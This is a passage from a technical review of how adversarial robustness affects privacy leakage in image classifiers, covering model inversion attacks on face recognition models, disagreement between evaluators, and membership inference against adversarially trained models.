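| 0.15 | 89.9% | 7.1% | 3.6% |

At budgets of 0.0005 and above, every treated model had a robust accuracy of zero.

The smallest positive value of λ tested already removes almost nine-tenths of the leakage, and larger values make little consistent difference. Over this range, λ therefore seems to turn most of the leakage on or off rather than adjust it gradually, although Torp and colleagues describe the vulnerability to adversarial examples as tunable. The model with λ = 0.15 is the least robust, yet it leaks slightly more than the models with λ between 0.04 and 0.10. These small differences could easily be due to chance, since there is only one model per setting and most of the attacks targeted only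 75 of the 530 people. Testing values between 0 and 0.01 would show whether leakage falls gradually as robustness does.

Training is also unstable. As the models start to rely on non-robust features, their accuracy sometimes drops sharply late in training, and without data augmentation training occasionally fails altogether. Torp and colleagues therefore saved a model whenever its validation accuracy reached a preset range, such as over 90% for FaceScrub. They report that reliance on non-robust features stays high even while accuracy fluctuates.

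Anti-adversarial training requires a moderate amount of computation. It needs only three to five steps of projected gradient descent per image, while adversarial training usually needs ten. Training a ResNet-18 on CelebA took 2.14 hours instead of 3.10.

### Other networks, attacks and images

The effect is large for most of the face models, but it varies a good deal. Each cell in this table gives the figure for the ordinary model, then the treated one:

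| Images and network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Plug and Play Attack | IF-GMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 95.8% → 93.9% | 88.2% → 5.8% | 98.7% → 8.4% |
| FaceScrub, DenseNet-169 | 94.7% → 93.3% | 89.0% → 5.8% | 98.3% → 12.4% |
| FaceScrub, ResNet-18 | 95.0% → 92.1% | 90.1% → 11.0% | 98.3% → 28.3% |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 83.8% → 81.9% | 49.7% → 4.9% | 79.3% → 18.8% |
| CelebA, DenseNet-169 | 85.6% → 83.6% | 50.3% → 8.6% | 82.0% → 38.9% |
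| CelebA, ResNet-18 (λ = 0.01) | 85.9% → 82.5% | 63.4% → 29.6% | 91.3% → 78.3% |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 (λ = 0.04) | 85.9% → 78.7% | 63.4% → 15.5% | 91.3% → 61.7% |
| Stanford Dogs, ResNet-152 | 86.7% → 81.4% | 82.0% → 38.6% | not reported |
| Stanford Dogs, ResNet-18 | 77.6% → 71.1% | 82.3% → 46.8% | not reported |

PPDG, an attack that also fine-tunes the generator as it goes, was at most 4.1% accurate against the treated ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 face models.

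The CelebA results for ResNet-18 fit the theory least well. With λ = 0.01, the treated model has a robust accuracy of zero at a budget of 0.0005, compared with 74.6% for the ordinary model. IF-GMI still recovers the right person from the treated model 78.3% of the time. A model can therefore be extremely fragile and still leak most of what an ordinary model leaks.

On ResNet-18, anti-adversarial training also loses its advantage over existing defences. The milder version of TL-DMI is slightly more accurate than anti-adversarial training on unaltered images (83.1%) and slightly less vulnerable to IF-GMI (75.0%). Torp and colleagues included ResNet-18 because a smaller network has less capacity to learn complex features. Limited capacity could explain the weak result, but they did not test this separately.

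The dog classifiers lost 5.3 and 6.5 percentage points of accuracy, more than any of the FaceScrub models, and attack accuracy fell by only about half.

### What caused the drop in leakage?

The experiment is strong evidence that adding the new term to the loss protects a model against these attacks. It is weaker evidence about why, because Torp and colleagues randomised λ, not the features. Changing λ lowered both robustness and leakage, but this doesn't prove that leakage fell *because* the model came to rely on different features.

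Their explanation is that a treated model recognises people largely by patterns nobody can see, so it contains little information about how a face looks. But the model could still use visible features even if its gradient no longer leads to them. The new term trains it to react strongly to tiny changes, and these reactions could outweigh the part of the gradient that comes from the face. In that case the likeness would still be in the model, and a different kind of attack might recover it.

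Low robust accuracy shows that tiny changes can alter the model's answer, but not that the model uses the same faint patterns to recognise people in ordinary photographs. In their experiment with relabelled images, Ilyas and colleagues took the alterations from a model that had finished training, and a new model learned enough from them to classify real photographs. Anti-adversarial training takes its alterations from the model that is still learning, so it could reward sensitivity to patterns that are useless for recognising anyone. Building a relabelled training set from an anti-adversarially trained model, and testing what a new model learns from it, would help to show whether the patterns are useful.

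The AutoAttack results rule out one simple form of hidden gradient in the anti-adversarially trained ResNet-152. When a defence merely blocks gradients, attacks that follow them tend to fail while random search succeeds. For example, at a budget of 0.031, one gradient attack left the ResNet-152 with negative label smoothing at 78.2% accuracy, while Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's scores, reduced it to 0.4%. The anti-adversarially trained ResNet-152 shows the opposite pattern. At a budget of 0.0005, the gradient attacks succeeded on every image, while Square Attack left 51.6% correctly classified. The model's gradients are therefore a very good guide to tiny changes, but they may still be a poor guide for reconstructing a face, which requires changing the picture a great deal.

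Smith and colleagues tested this more directly by attacking the same ResNet-152 with two altered versions of the Plug and Play Attack, and neither improved on 5.8%. The largest increase for any anti-adversarially trained model was on the DenseNet-169 trained on CelebA, from 8.6% to 10.9%. These results make it less likely that the original attack failed only because of a badly chosen loss or step size.

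However, both altered attacks still follow the target model's gradient, and the generator can produce almost none of the image changes that the gradient calls for. Both explanations predict this low alignment, so it doesn't prove that the face is gone. Trap-MID's alignment is even lower, yet one of the altered attacks more than doubled the leakage from Trap-MID.

An attack that doesn't use the target's gradients would separate the two explanations better. The attacker could read only the scores, or only the predicted names, or could train an ordinary copy of the model on its answers and invert the copy. Neither paper reports such a test on anti-adversarially trained models. Torp and colleagues limited their study to white-box attacks because these are probably stronger at high resolution, which is sensible for finding the most leakage from an ordinary model. But if a defence may have spoiled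 the gradients, a weaker attack that doesn't use them can be more informative.

Researchers could also run a check that takes less work, which is to test a treated model on good reconstructions from an undefended one. If the treated model classifies them as the right people, it still recognises visible likenesses, and the attack must have failed to find them. If it doesn't, that would support the view that the treated model depends on patterns found in real photographs but not in generated faces.

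The feature explanation is plausible. It predicted the result in advance, and the evidence so far mostly fits it. But the stronger claim that non-robust features themselves cause the privacy has not been established.

### Why the reverse does not follow

Even if making a model less robust reduces leakage, the experiment can't show that making it more robust increases leakage, because it compares ordinary models only with less robust ones. Like the regression, it covers only low levels of robustness.

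A model inversion attack needs some visible features in the gradient. Removing them can stop the attack, but once there are enough, adding more may not make the attack much more effective.

Adversarial training can also discard faint details that help distinguish similar people, so a reconstruction might look more like a face but less like the right person. By the standard measure, Smith and colleagues' adversarially trained FaceScrub models leaked less than the undefended ones, although that result depends heavily on the evaluator. Researchers can learn how raising robustness affects leakage only by raising it and measuring the leakage, as Mejia and colleagues did on a small scale.

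### The price of relying on faint patterns

The most obvious drawback of anti-adversarial training is that it makes the model more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which an attacker can exploit without access to the weights. With perturbations limited to 0.0025, less than one step of brightness, Square Attack left the ordinary ResNet-152 with 89.4% accuracy and the anti-adversarially trained one with 10.1%.

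Models that rely on faint patterns may also fail without an attacker. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) studied this with five sets of small medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal scans. They repeated Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment, in which only non-robust features match the training labels. They then tested the models on ordinary images and on images altered by blurring, noise, compression or changes in contrast. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

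Non-robust features were quite useful on ordinary images. Models trained only on them reached 59.24% accuracy on the tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on the chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. On the altered images, these models did only slightly better than guessing for every dataset except the chest X-rays.

Mouton and colleagues also compared models trained normally with adversarially trained ones:

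| Images | Training | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Normal | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | Normal | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 percentage points across the five datasets. It raised accuracy on altered images by 8 to 33 points on most datasets, with the chest X-rays again the exception.

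If the same holds for anti-adversarial training, a hospital that used it to protect patients' scans could end up with a classifier that fails after a change of scanner or file format. Mouton and colleagues did not test that method, however, and their study was limited to artificial alterations, images of 32 by 32 pixels, and models of the same design. Their relabelled images also contained changes of up to 4/255, about a hundred times the budget used to train the main face model, so the two kinds of model may rely on quite different patterns.

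The face models may cope better with everyday variation, because Torp and colleagues trained them on randomly cropped and recoloured pictures. But they measured accuracy only on unaltered and adversarial images, so we don't know how the models handle blurred or compressed faces.

Torp and colleagues presented anti-adversarial training as a defence that outperforms seven others. In their later paper, they call it a "causal instrument" and no longer consider it a practical defence.

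## Stronger attacks and a second evaluator

Making a face classifier less robust made it leak much less. Smith and colleagues tested the effect of increasing robustness by adversarially training high-resolution face classifiers and attacking them alongside undefended and defended ones. By the usual measure, the adversarially trained models leaked less than the undefended one, the opposite of what the feature explanation predicts. The researchers then changed both the attack and the evaluator to find out whether the theory or the measurement was wrong.

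### Thirteen ways to train a face classifier

The study covers 52 models, one for each combination of 13 training methods, two networks (ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169) and two datasets (FaceScrub and CelebA). Each attack targeted 100 people. Two of the methods are adversarial training with a smaller and a larger budget (0.01 and 0.031 on FaceScrub, 0.0025 and 0.01 on CelebA). Another five are ordinary training, anti-adversarial training, MID, BiDO and TL-DMI. Four more are defences that Torp and colleagues left out of their main regression: negative label smoothing, which makes a model overconfident; Trap-MID, which plants a decoy pattern; RoLSS, which removes a shortcut connection; and RoLSS-SSF, which only weakens that connection.

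The last two are MIDRE and MixUp. MIDRE is a defence that erases random parts of the training images so that the model is seldom trained on a whole face. MixUp blends pairs of training images and their labels, and is commonly used to improve accuracy rather than as a defence.

### A different loss and larger steps

Smith and colleagues suspected that some defences only make the Plug and Play Attack's search fail. They built two variants of the attack that take much larger steps, which can move the search past places where it would otherwise get stuck. They kept the generator and target models the same.

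One variant uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which Struppek and colleagues had dropped because its gradient shrinks as the model becomes certain. The other borrows from negative label smoothing. It changes the gradient for the target class's logit from p − 1 to p − q, where p is the class's predicted probability and q is slightly greater than 1, so the gradient never reaches zero.

Changing the attack can greatly increase its accuracy against negative label smoothing. The defence's developers had tried the ordinary loss and a higher learning rate, but never together. On the ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, the original attack is 10.5% accurate. With a higher learning rate, the attack reaches 46.7% using the ordinary loss and 69.2% using the smoothed loss.

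The variants do not always help. Against BiDO on the same network and dataset, the ordinary loss with larger steps lowered attack accuracy from 75.4% to 57.5%. Smith and colleagues therefore report the highest leakage across the original attack and both variants. This maximum can never be lower than the original result, so some increase is almost inevitable, but it is a suitable lower bound on leakage because an attacker could run all three attacks. For ResNet-152, at least one variant beat the original attack on 25 of the 26 combinations of training method and dataset, all except anti-adversarial training on FaceScrub.

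Smith and colleagues call these *adaptive attacks*, a term for attacks tailored to the defence they face. But they used the same two variants against every model, so an attack designed for one defence might recover more.

### The same images, scored twice

The second evaluator has the same Inception-v3 design as the standard one, but Smith and colleagues trained it adversarially with a budget of 0.031. It is somewhat less accurate on real photographs, recognising 93.3% of FaceScrub test faces, compared with 96.9% for the standard evaluator, and 83.4% of CelebA faces, compared with 91.2%. Both evaluators scored the same saved reconstructions, so any difference between their results comes from the evaluators.

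This table covers the ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub. "Strongest" means the highest leakage across the three attacks, taken separately for each measure.

| Training method | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.0025 | Original attack, standard evaluator | Original attack, robust evaluator | Strongest attack, standard evaluator | Strongest attack, robust evaluator | FaceNet distance, original → strongest |
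|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 5.4% | 82.3% | 46.3% | 96.9% | 76.4% | 0.806 → 0.712 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.01 | 89.1% | 67.6% | 93.4% | 84.2% | 97.0% | 0.758 → 0.758 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.031 | 84.8% | 43.0% | 90.1% | 63.2% | 96.0% | 0.849 → 0.829 |
| MixUp | 0.0% | 48.8% | 33.1% | 90.6% | 71.9% | 0.932 → 0.725 |
| BiDO | 10.3% | 75.4% | 49.4% | 87.6% | 65.7% | 0.832 → 0.797 |
| Trap-MID | 0.0% | 40.1% | 23.2% | 87.3% | 65.5% | 0.980 → 0.777 |
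| MIDRE | 3.9% | 45.6% | 34.3% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 0.891 → 0.815 |
| Negative label smoothing | 6.8% | 10.5% | 6.9% | 69.2% | 47.6% | 1.217 → 0.796 |
| RoLSS | 0.9% | 47.4% | 47.0% | 63.1% | 58.1% | 0.858 → 0.832 |
| MID | 0.6% | 39.1% | 21.9% | 59.0% | 36.4% | 0.950 → 0.867 |
| RoLSS-SSF | 1.3% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 49.2% | 46.9% | 0.918 → 0.894 |
| TL-DMI | 0.0% | 15.1% | 13.1% | 45.9% | 33.8% | 1.088 → 0.954 |
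| Anti-adversarial | 0.0% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.225 → 1.225 |

With the original attack and the standard evaluator, leakage falls as the training budget rises. With the robust evaluator, leakage is instead higher for the adversarially trained models. This evaluator recognises the right person in 46.3% of the undefended model's reconstructions and in more than 90% of those from either adversarially trained model. Changing the evaluator raises the recognition rate by no more than one percentage point for any other model.

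The result is similar for DenseNet-169. The standard evaluator recognises 89.0% of the undefended model's FaceScrub reconstructions, compared with 73.7% and 46.5% for the adversarially trained models. The robust evaluator recognises 64.1%, 95.9% and 91.9% respectively. For ResNet-152 on CelebA, the standard evaluator recognises 45.9%, 41.5% and 26.6%, and the robust evaluator recognises 51.8%, 71.3% and 73.4%.

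A lower FaceNet distance means more leakage. With the original attack on ResNet-152 and FaceScrub, the model with the smaller training budget leaks more than the undefended model by this measure (0.758 compared with 0.806), and the model with the larger budget leaks less (0.849).

Under the stronger attacks, the undefended model's FaceNet distance falls to 0.712, lower than for either adversarially trained model. For the model with the smaller budget, attack accuracy on the standard evaluator rises from 67.6% to 84.2%, but neither attack variant brings the reconstructed faces closer to the real person by FaceNet distance. Some of the increase may therefore come from patterns that raise the evaluator's score without improving the likeness.

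Even with the robust evaluator, the adversarially trained models do not always leak more. When Smith and colleagues used the smoothed loss against DenseNet-169 models trained on CelebA, the robust evaluator recognised 75.9% of the reconstructions from the undefended model and 70.0% of those from the model with the larger budget. The model with the larger budget was also much less accurate on real faces, at 70.1% compared with 85.6% for the undefended model.

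### False positives in the standard measure

In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) tested how far the standard evaluator can be trusted by checking it with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that takes images and text. They gave Gemini a reconstruction and four real photographs of the targeted person and asked whether all five images showed the same person. On pairs of real FaceScrub photographs, Gemini's answer was yes for 93.84% of matching pairs and 4.41% of non-matching pairs.

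The Plug and Play Attack against an undefended ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub was 86.84% accurate by the standard evaluator but 30.26% by Gemini. The standard evaluator accepted 90.88% of the reconstructions that Gemini accepted and 85.09% of those that Gemini rejected, so it barely distinguished between them. The gap in accuracy was wider for IF-GMI, a stronger attack, using a generator trained on faces from works of art. Its accuracy against a ResNet-18 was 72.50% by the standard evaluator and 1.56% by Gemini.

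Ho and colleagues explain these false positives as adversarial examples in reverse, in which the face looks like someone else but the model identifies it as the targeted person. The attack can produce such a face because it searches for a high score, not a likeness. The face can also fool the evaluator, since the evaluator learned from the same photographs to tell the same people apart.

To support this, the researchers compared reconstructions that did not show the targeted person with photographs of strangers who were assigned names at random. The standard evaluator accepted 89.04% of the failed reconstructions and 0.94% of the strangers. This comparison probably overstates the effect, because a failed reconstruction may still have the right hair colour or face shape, while a random stranger usually won't. Photographs of lookalikes would be a fairer control.

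Gemini also makes mistakes. Four people each judged 300 reconstructions, and Ho and colleagues kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the images that people accepted, but also 22.88% of those they rejected. In another comparison with human judgement, the standard evaluator did clearly worse than Gemini, with a false-positive rate of 43.70% compared with 15.13%. But 43.70% is only about half the rate estimated from Gemini's answers for most attacks on FaceScrub models.

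A user study in *MIBench* (2024), a software library for comparing attacks, also casts doubt on rankings by attack accuracy. In the study, 160 people looked at five private photographs of a person and picked the three most similar reconstructions. They picked 56.4% of the images from the Plug and Play Attack and 41.9% of those from IF-GMI. But on Smith and colleagues' undefended FaceScrub model, IF-GMI scores better on both the standard evaluator and FaceNet distance, so FaceNet distance may not settle disagreements between evaluators either.

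False positives can also change the ranking of defences. Ho and colleagues attacked ResNet-101 models trained on FaceScrub:

| ResNet-101 model | Standard evaluator | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.69% | 28.68% |
| RoLSS | 43.47% | 19.46% |
| TL-DMI | 34.17% | 25.09% |
| Negative label smoothing | 16.56% | 10.54% |

TL-DMI reduces leakage by about 50 percentage points when measured with the standard evaluator, but by less than four when measured with Gemini. This discrepancy matters for the link between robustness and privacy because TL-DMI provided most of the evidence in the original regression that robustness matters separately from accuracy. However, Smith and colleagues did find a large benefit from TL-DMI when they measured FaceNet distance, though on a different network. Ho and Koh helped develop both TL-DMI and RoLSS.

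### Likeness or shared features?

The robust evaluator's results may mean that adversarially trained models leak better likenesses, which the standard evaluator misses because it relies partly on patterns that those models do not use. They may instead mean that the robust evaluator gives higher scores to models that have learned the same features it has, whether or not people would recognise the face. Smith and colleagues use the disagreement to show how much measured leakage depends on the choice of evaluator, without treating either one as the truth.

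Research on human perception gives some support to the first interpretation. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) studied networks that convert images into lists of numbers, including CLIP, which was trained on pictures and their captions. They used these numbers to decide which of two images looked more like a third, and compared the results with people's choices. On one standard test, adversarial training raised agreement with people from 85.1% to 91.1% for one version of CLIP and from 81.7% to as much as 89.1% for a larger one. However, the test measures similarity in things such as pose, colour and shape, not whether two faces belong to the same person.

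The robust evaluator's score for the undefended model, 46.3%, is also more plausible than the standard evaluator's because it is much closer to the 30.26% measured with Gemini for the same attack, network design and dataset. This suggests that the robust evaluator accepts fewer false positives from ordinary models, but does not show that it is equally strict with robust ones.

There is evidence that robust models respond similarly to images generated from one another. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, altered images until a model's internal features matched those for a different image, then showed the results to a second model with the same level of robustness. As robustness increased, the two models' predictions agreed more often on these images, but average agreement on ordinary photographs fell. *Measuring Representational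 Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) also found that adversarially trained networks of different designs tend to ignore the same changes to an image, and that ordinary and adversarially trained networks overlap less in the changes they ignore.

A robust evaluator could therefore accept a robust model's reconstructions more readily than a person would. But the models could also give the same label because the reconstructions do contain the class's visible features. These experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

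Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared robust classifiers with people more directly in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one classifier labeled a picture a lion and the other labeled it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. Searching for these pictures resembles a model inversion attack, since it involves looking for a generated image that a robust model assigns to a chosen class.

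The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is partly due to the design, because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so exactly one matched each person's choice and their average had to be 50%. The informative finding is that none of the four did much better than the others, even though people mostly agreed among themselves.

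An evaluator doesn't guide the attack, so the robust evaluator is better judged by the results for classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 such robust classifiers, which on average matched an individual's choice 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Robustness alone therefore doesn't make a classifier a good substitute for a person.

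The experiment had no ordinary classifiers for comparison, so it can't show that a robust evaluator is worse than an ordinary one. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on small images that suggests the reverse. In that work, people tended to agree with the robust classifier on images designed to make it and an ordinary classifier disagree.

In Smith and colleagues' study, with the strongest attack, the robust evaluator recognises 97.0% and 96.0% of the reconstructions from the adversarially trained FaceScrub models, more than the 93.3% of real test photographs that it recognises. Clear, front-facing portraits may simply be easier to recognise than real photographs. But the search may also exaggerate whatever the two models rely on, making the reconstructions easier for a classifier to recognise than the real face. The same doubt applies to the standard evaluator's 96.9% for the undefended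 model, which equals its accuracy on real photographs.

Researchers could settle the question by repeating Fredrikson and colleagues' test, in which people used a reconstruction to pick the targeted person out of a line-up, on both robust and ordinary models. None of these studies did that for adversarially trained face classifiers. The theory gives good reason to expect reconstructions from these classifiers to look more like faces, but a clear face can still be the wrong person's. For now, the robust evaluator's results are evidence that the standard measure understates leakage from these models, but not that they leak twice as much as undefended ones.

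### Testing the regression on other models

Smith and colleagues next asked whether robustness predicts leakage beyond the defences in the original regression. They tested this on 32 models: the four negative label smoothing models and the models for Trap-MID, RoLSS, RoLSS-SSF, MIDRE, MixUp and each strength of adversarial training. They left out anti-adversarial training because it is designed to lower robustness.

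They first used Torp and colleagues' published coefficients. They then refitted the equation to 16 models (undefended, MID, BiDO and TL-DMI) and applied it to the same 32 models, none of which were used in the fit. They repeated this with the strongest attack, with the robust evaluator and with both.

| Coefficients | Attack and evaluator | Pseudo-R² on the other 32 models | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
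| Published | Original attack, standard evaluator | 0.317 | 34.3 points |
| Refitted | Original attack, standard evaluator | 0.598 | 28.1 points |
| Refitted | Strongest attack, standard evaluator | 0.655 | 20.5 points |
| Refitted | Original attack, robust evaluator | 0.701 | 16.4 points |
| Refitted | Strongest attack, robust evaluator | 0.740 | 15.6 points |

Refitting, before any change to the attack or evaluator, accounts for two-thirds of the improvement in pseudo-R² but only a third of the improvement in typical error. Typical error here is the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses.

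The adversarially trained ResNet-152 with the larger budget shows why the evaluator matters so much. With the original attack and the standard evaluator, the refitted equation predicts 95.8% leakage for this FaceScrub model, while the measured figure is 43.0%. With both changes, the prediction is:

log-odds = −1.917 + 3.142 × 0.891 + 4.662 × 0.848 + 0.429 × 0.877 − 1.229 × 0.884 = 4.13

The numbers after the multiplication signs are the model's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy at budgets of 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001. The predicted log-odds of 4.13 correspond to 98.4%, compared with a measured 96.0%. The prediction hardly changed, but the measured figure rose closer to it.

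This risks circular reasoning. If the robust evaluator gives robust models higher scores for reasons other than likeness, using it will automatically strengthen the correlation between robustness and leakage. The rise from 0.598 to 0.655 came from stronger attacks alone, so it doesn't have this problem, but it is small.

The eight adversarially trained models, out of 32 in total, may also have a large influence on the fit. Their robust accuracies are between 63% and 89% at a budget of 0.0025, while none of the other 24 models exceeds 18%. An equation could therefore fit well by separating the two groups, without correctly ranking the models within each. Smith and colleagues don't report the fit for the 24 models alone.

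### Coefficients that do not hold still

The link between robustness and leakage would be more convincing if each predictor had a similar effect in both papers. Instead, the coefficients change considerably:

| Predictor | Published by Torp and colleagues | Refitted, original attack and standard evaluator | Refitted, strongest attack and robust evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | −0.192 | 6.422 | 3.142 |
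| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0025 | 12.827 | 3.434 | 4.662 |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0005 | 0.737 | 1.608 | 0.429 |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.00001 | 4.390 | −1.222 | −1.229 |

The coefficient at 0.0025 is positive throughout, but refitting cuts it by almost three-quarters and changes the sign of the coefficient at 0.00001. Clean accuracy, which had almost no effect in the first paper, has a large positive coefficient in the second. This weakens Torp and colleagues' conclusion that clean accuracy is of little use for predicting leakage once robustness is known, and it gives new support to the argument in *The Secret Revealer* that more accurate models leak more.

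Part of the change comes from the models used for fitting, since the second paper replaces ResNet-18 with DenseNet-169 and omits two of the TL-DMI models. But such large shifts are also expected when predictors overlap as heavily as these do, and they make it unwise to read any single coefficient as a measure of how much robustness reduces privacy.

The same three researchers wrote both papers, and the second reuses many of the trained models from the first. No other group has yet repeated the comparison with its own models.

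### Fragile models that leak

Trap-MID and MixUp, two of the FaceScrub models in the main table, have almost no robust accuracy at a budget of 0.0025 but leak heavily under the strongest inversion attack. Attack accuracy is 87.3% for Trap-MID and 90.6% for MixUp with the standard evaluator, and 65.5% and 71.9% with the robust one.

MixUp is the milder exception. The undefended model is nearly as fragile as MixUp at this budget, with a robust accuracy of 5.4%, and MixUp still classifies 78.9% of images correctly at the smaller budget of 0.0005. MixUp also has the highest accuracy of the 13 models on unaltered faces, at 97.1%, which is the main reason the refitted equations predict high leakage for it.

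Trap-MID is harder to explain. Both it and TL-DMI have zero robust accuracy at 0.0025 and 0.0005. At 0.00001, Trap-MID reaches 85.6% and TL-DMI reaches 83.6%, and their clean accuracies are 92.6% and 89.1%. From these similar inputs, the equation for the strongest attack and robust evaluator predicts leakage of 49% for Trap-MID and 46% for TL-DMI, but the measured figures are 66% and 34%.

This may be because Trap-MID's decoy pattern makes the model respond to tiny changes in its input without replacing the visible features it uses to recognise people. The original attack would then find the decoy, while the variants would get past it and recover the face. If so, a model with low robust accuracy has some non-robust features but may still have robust ones.

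### A stronger attack that gained little

Smith and colleagues also applied the new losses and larger steps to IF-GMI, using the 13 ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub. Leakage, as measured by the standard evaluator, rose for only three of them. Attack accuracy increased from 8.7% to 53.2% against negative label smoothing, but the gains were small for RoLSS (51.2% to 54.6%) and RoLSS-SSF (34.0% to 39.9%).

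For the other ten, both variants did worse than the original IF-GMI. Against the undefended model, for example, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 90.8% with the smoothed loss and to 78.1% with the ordinary one. Smith and colleagues suggest trying other step sizes. IF-GMI searches the generator differently, so there is no reason to expect the same step sizes to suit both attacks.

Which attack recovers the most also depends on the model. Unmodified IF-GMI beats every version of the Plug and Play Attack on the undefended model, but against Trap-MID it reaches only 63.3%, while the strongest version of the Plug and Play Attack reaches 87.3%. A defence that resists one strong attack may therefore fail against another that is weaker on undefended models.

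The evaluators still disagree under IF-GMI. The standard evaluator recognises 97.6% of reconstructions from the undefended model, 89.9% from the adversarially trained model with the smaller training budget, and 67.7% from the one with the larger budget. The robust evaluator recognises 75.4%, 98.6% and 97.5%, respectively. The FaceNet distances are 0.724, 0.730 and 0.788, so by that measure the first two models leak about equally and the third leaks less.

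## Membership inference and gradient inversion against robust models

Researchers can check the results of *membership inference* and *gradient inversion* more directly than those of model inversion, where judges can disagree about whether a reconstructed face is close enough to the real one to count as a leak. In membership inference, the attacker has a record, such as a photograph, and tries to determine whether it was in the training set. In gradient inversion, the attacker sees an update computed from private images during training and reconstructs the images from it. Adversarial training made both attacks easier in most experiments, but not always for the same reason.

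### Telling members from non-members

Membership is sensitive when being in the training set reveals something about a person. For example, if a hospital trains a model on its patients' records, everyone in the training set was a patient there.

The simplest attack relies on the fact that models tend to be more confident about images they trained on. The attacker submits an image and guesses "member" if the score for the correct class is above a threshold. Researchers usually test this on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing is right half the time. The *membership advantage* rescales the result so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 100%:

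advantage = 2 × (accuracy − 50%)

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, attacked models trained with six defences. Three were forms of adversarial training, and three were provable defences, which calculate a guaranteed limit on the harm any permitted change could do and train the model to keep that limit low. The datasets were Yale Face (2,414 photographs of 38 people under varied lighting), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10.

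The researchers also designed two new attacks. In one, the attacker makes an adversarial version of the image and checks how confident the model still is in the correct class. The other is for models with provable defences and uses the guaranteed worst-case confidence instead. This table gives the best result from the threshold attacks. Its provable defence is interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each layer could produce.

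| Data and training | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Membership attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face, ordinary | 98.25% | 4.53% | 2.92% | 55.85% |
| Yale Face, adversarial | 96.69% | 99.00% | 77.63% | 68.83% |
| Yale Face, provable | 85.80% | 94.42% | 69.68% | 76.05% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 92.18% | 4.35% | 4.14% | 57.12% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 90.88% | 96.91% | 68.06% | 64.49% |
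| Fashion-MNIST, provable | 86.26% | 82.60% | 78.44% | 52.67% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.01% | 0% | 0% | 57.43% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 87.25% | 96.08% | 46.61% | 75.67% |

The paper's headline figure, a membership advantage up to 4.5 times as large, comes from the provable defence on Yale Face, where the advantage rose from 11.70% to 52.10%. With standard adversarial training, the advantage was 3.2 times as large on Yale Face, twice as large on Fashion-MNIST and 3.5 times as large on CIFAR-10. These figures slightly overstate the attack's success, because Song and colleagues picked the threshold that worked best. A real attacker would have to estimate it, for example from other models trained on similar data.

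### Why members stand out

Adversarial training teaches a model to classify each training image correctly even when the image is slightly altered. This protection carries over poorly to new images. The robust CIFAR-10 model withstands attacks on 96.08% of its training images but only 46.61% of test images, so an attacker can infer whether an image was in the training set by altering it slightly and checking whether the model stays confident. This test doesn't work on an ordinary model, because it fails on altered training and test images alike.

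Further experiments support this explanation. When Song and colleagues made adversarial examples from half, three-quarters and all of the CIFAR-10 training images, attack accuracy was 67.20%, 72.22% and 75.67%, respectively. They also removed 60 images from the training set, ten at a time, and retrained the models. Removing an image changed the robust model's confidence in it more than the ordinary model's. On Yale Face, they added a penalty that cut the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images from 21 to 11 percentage points, and attack accuracy fell from 68.83% to 63.14%.

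Training with a larger perturbation budget also increased the leak. Attack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.54% at a budget of 2/255, 72.43% at 4/255 and 75.67% at 8/255.

The provable defences on Fashion-MNIST seem to be an exception, since all three leaked less than the ordinary model. But they also fitted the data poorly, with 75% to 90% accuracy on unaltered training images and 74% to 86% on test images, compared with 100% and 92% for the ordinary model. A model that fits its training images poorly gives an attacker little to detect. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Adversarially Robust Deep Learning Models* (2019), reported the same trade-off between accuracy and privacy.

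To check the explanation, they trained a network with a provable defence on a fifth of CIFAR-10, few enough images for the network to fit. Attack accuracy was 71.50% with ordinary training and 78.50% with the defence at a budget of 0.75/255. It fell to 72.69% at 1.5/255, where the network again fit its training data poorly. The low leakage on Fashion-MNIST therefore probably came from underfitting, not from the guarantee.

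### When robust training leaks less

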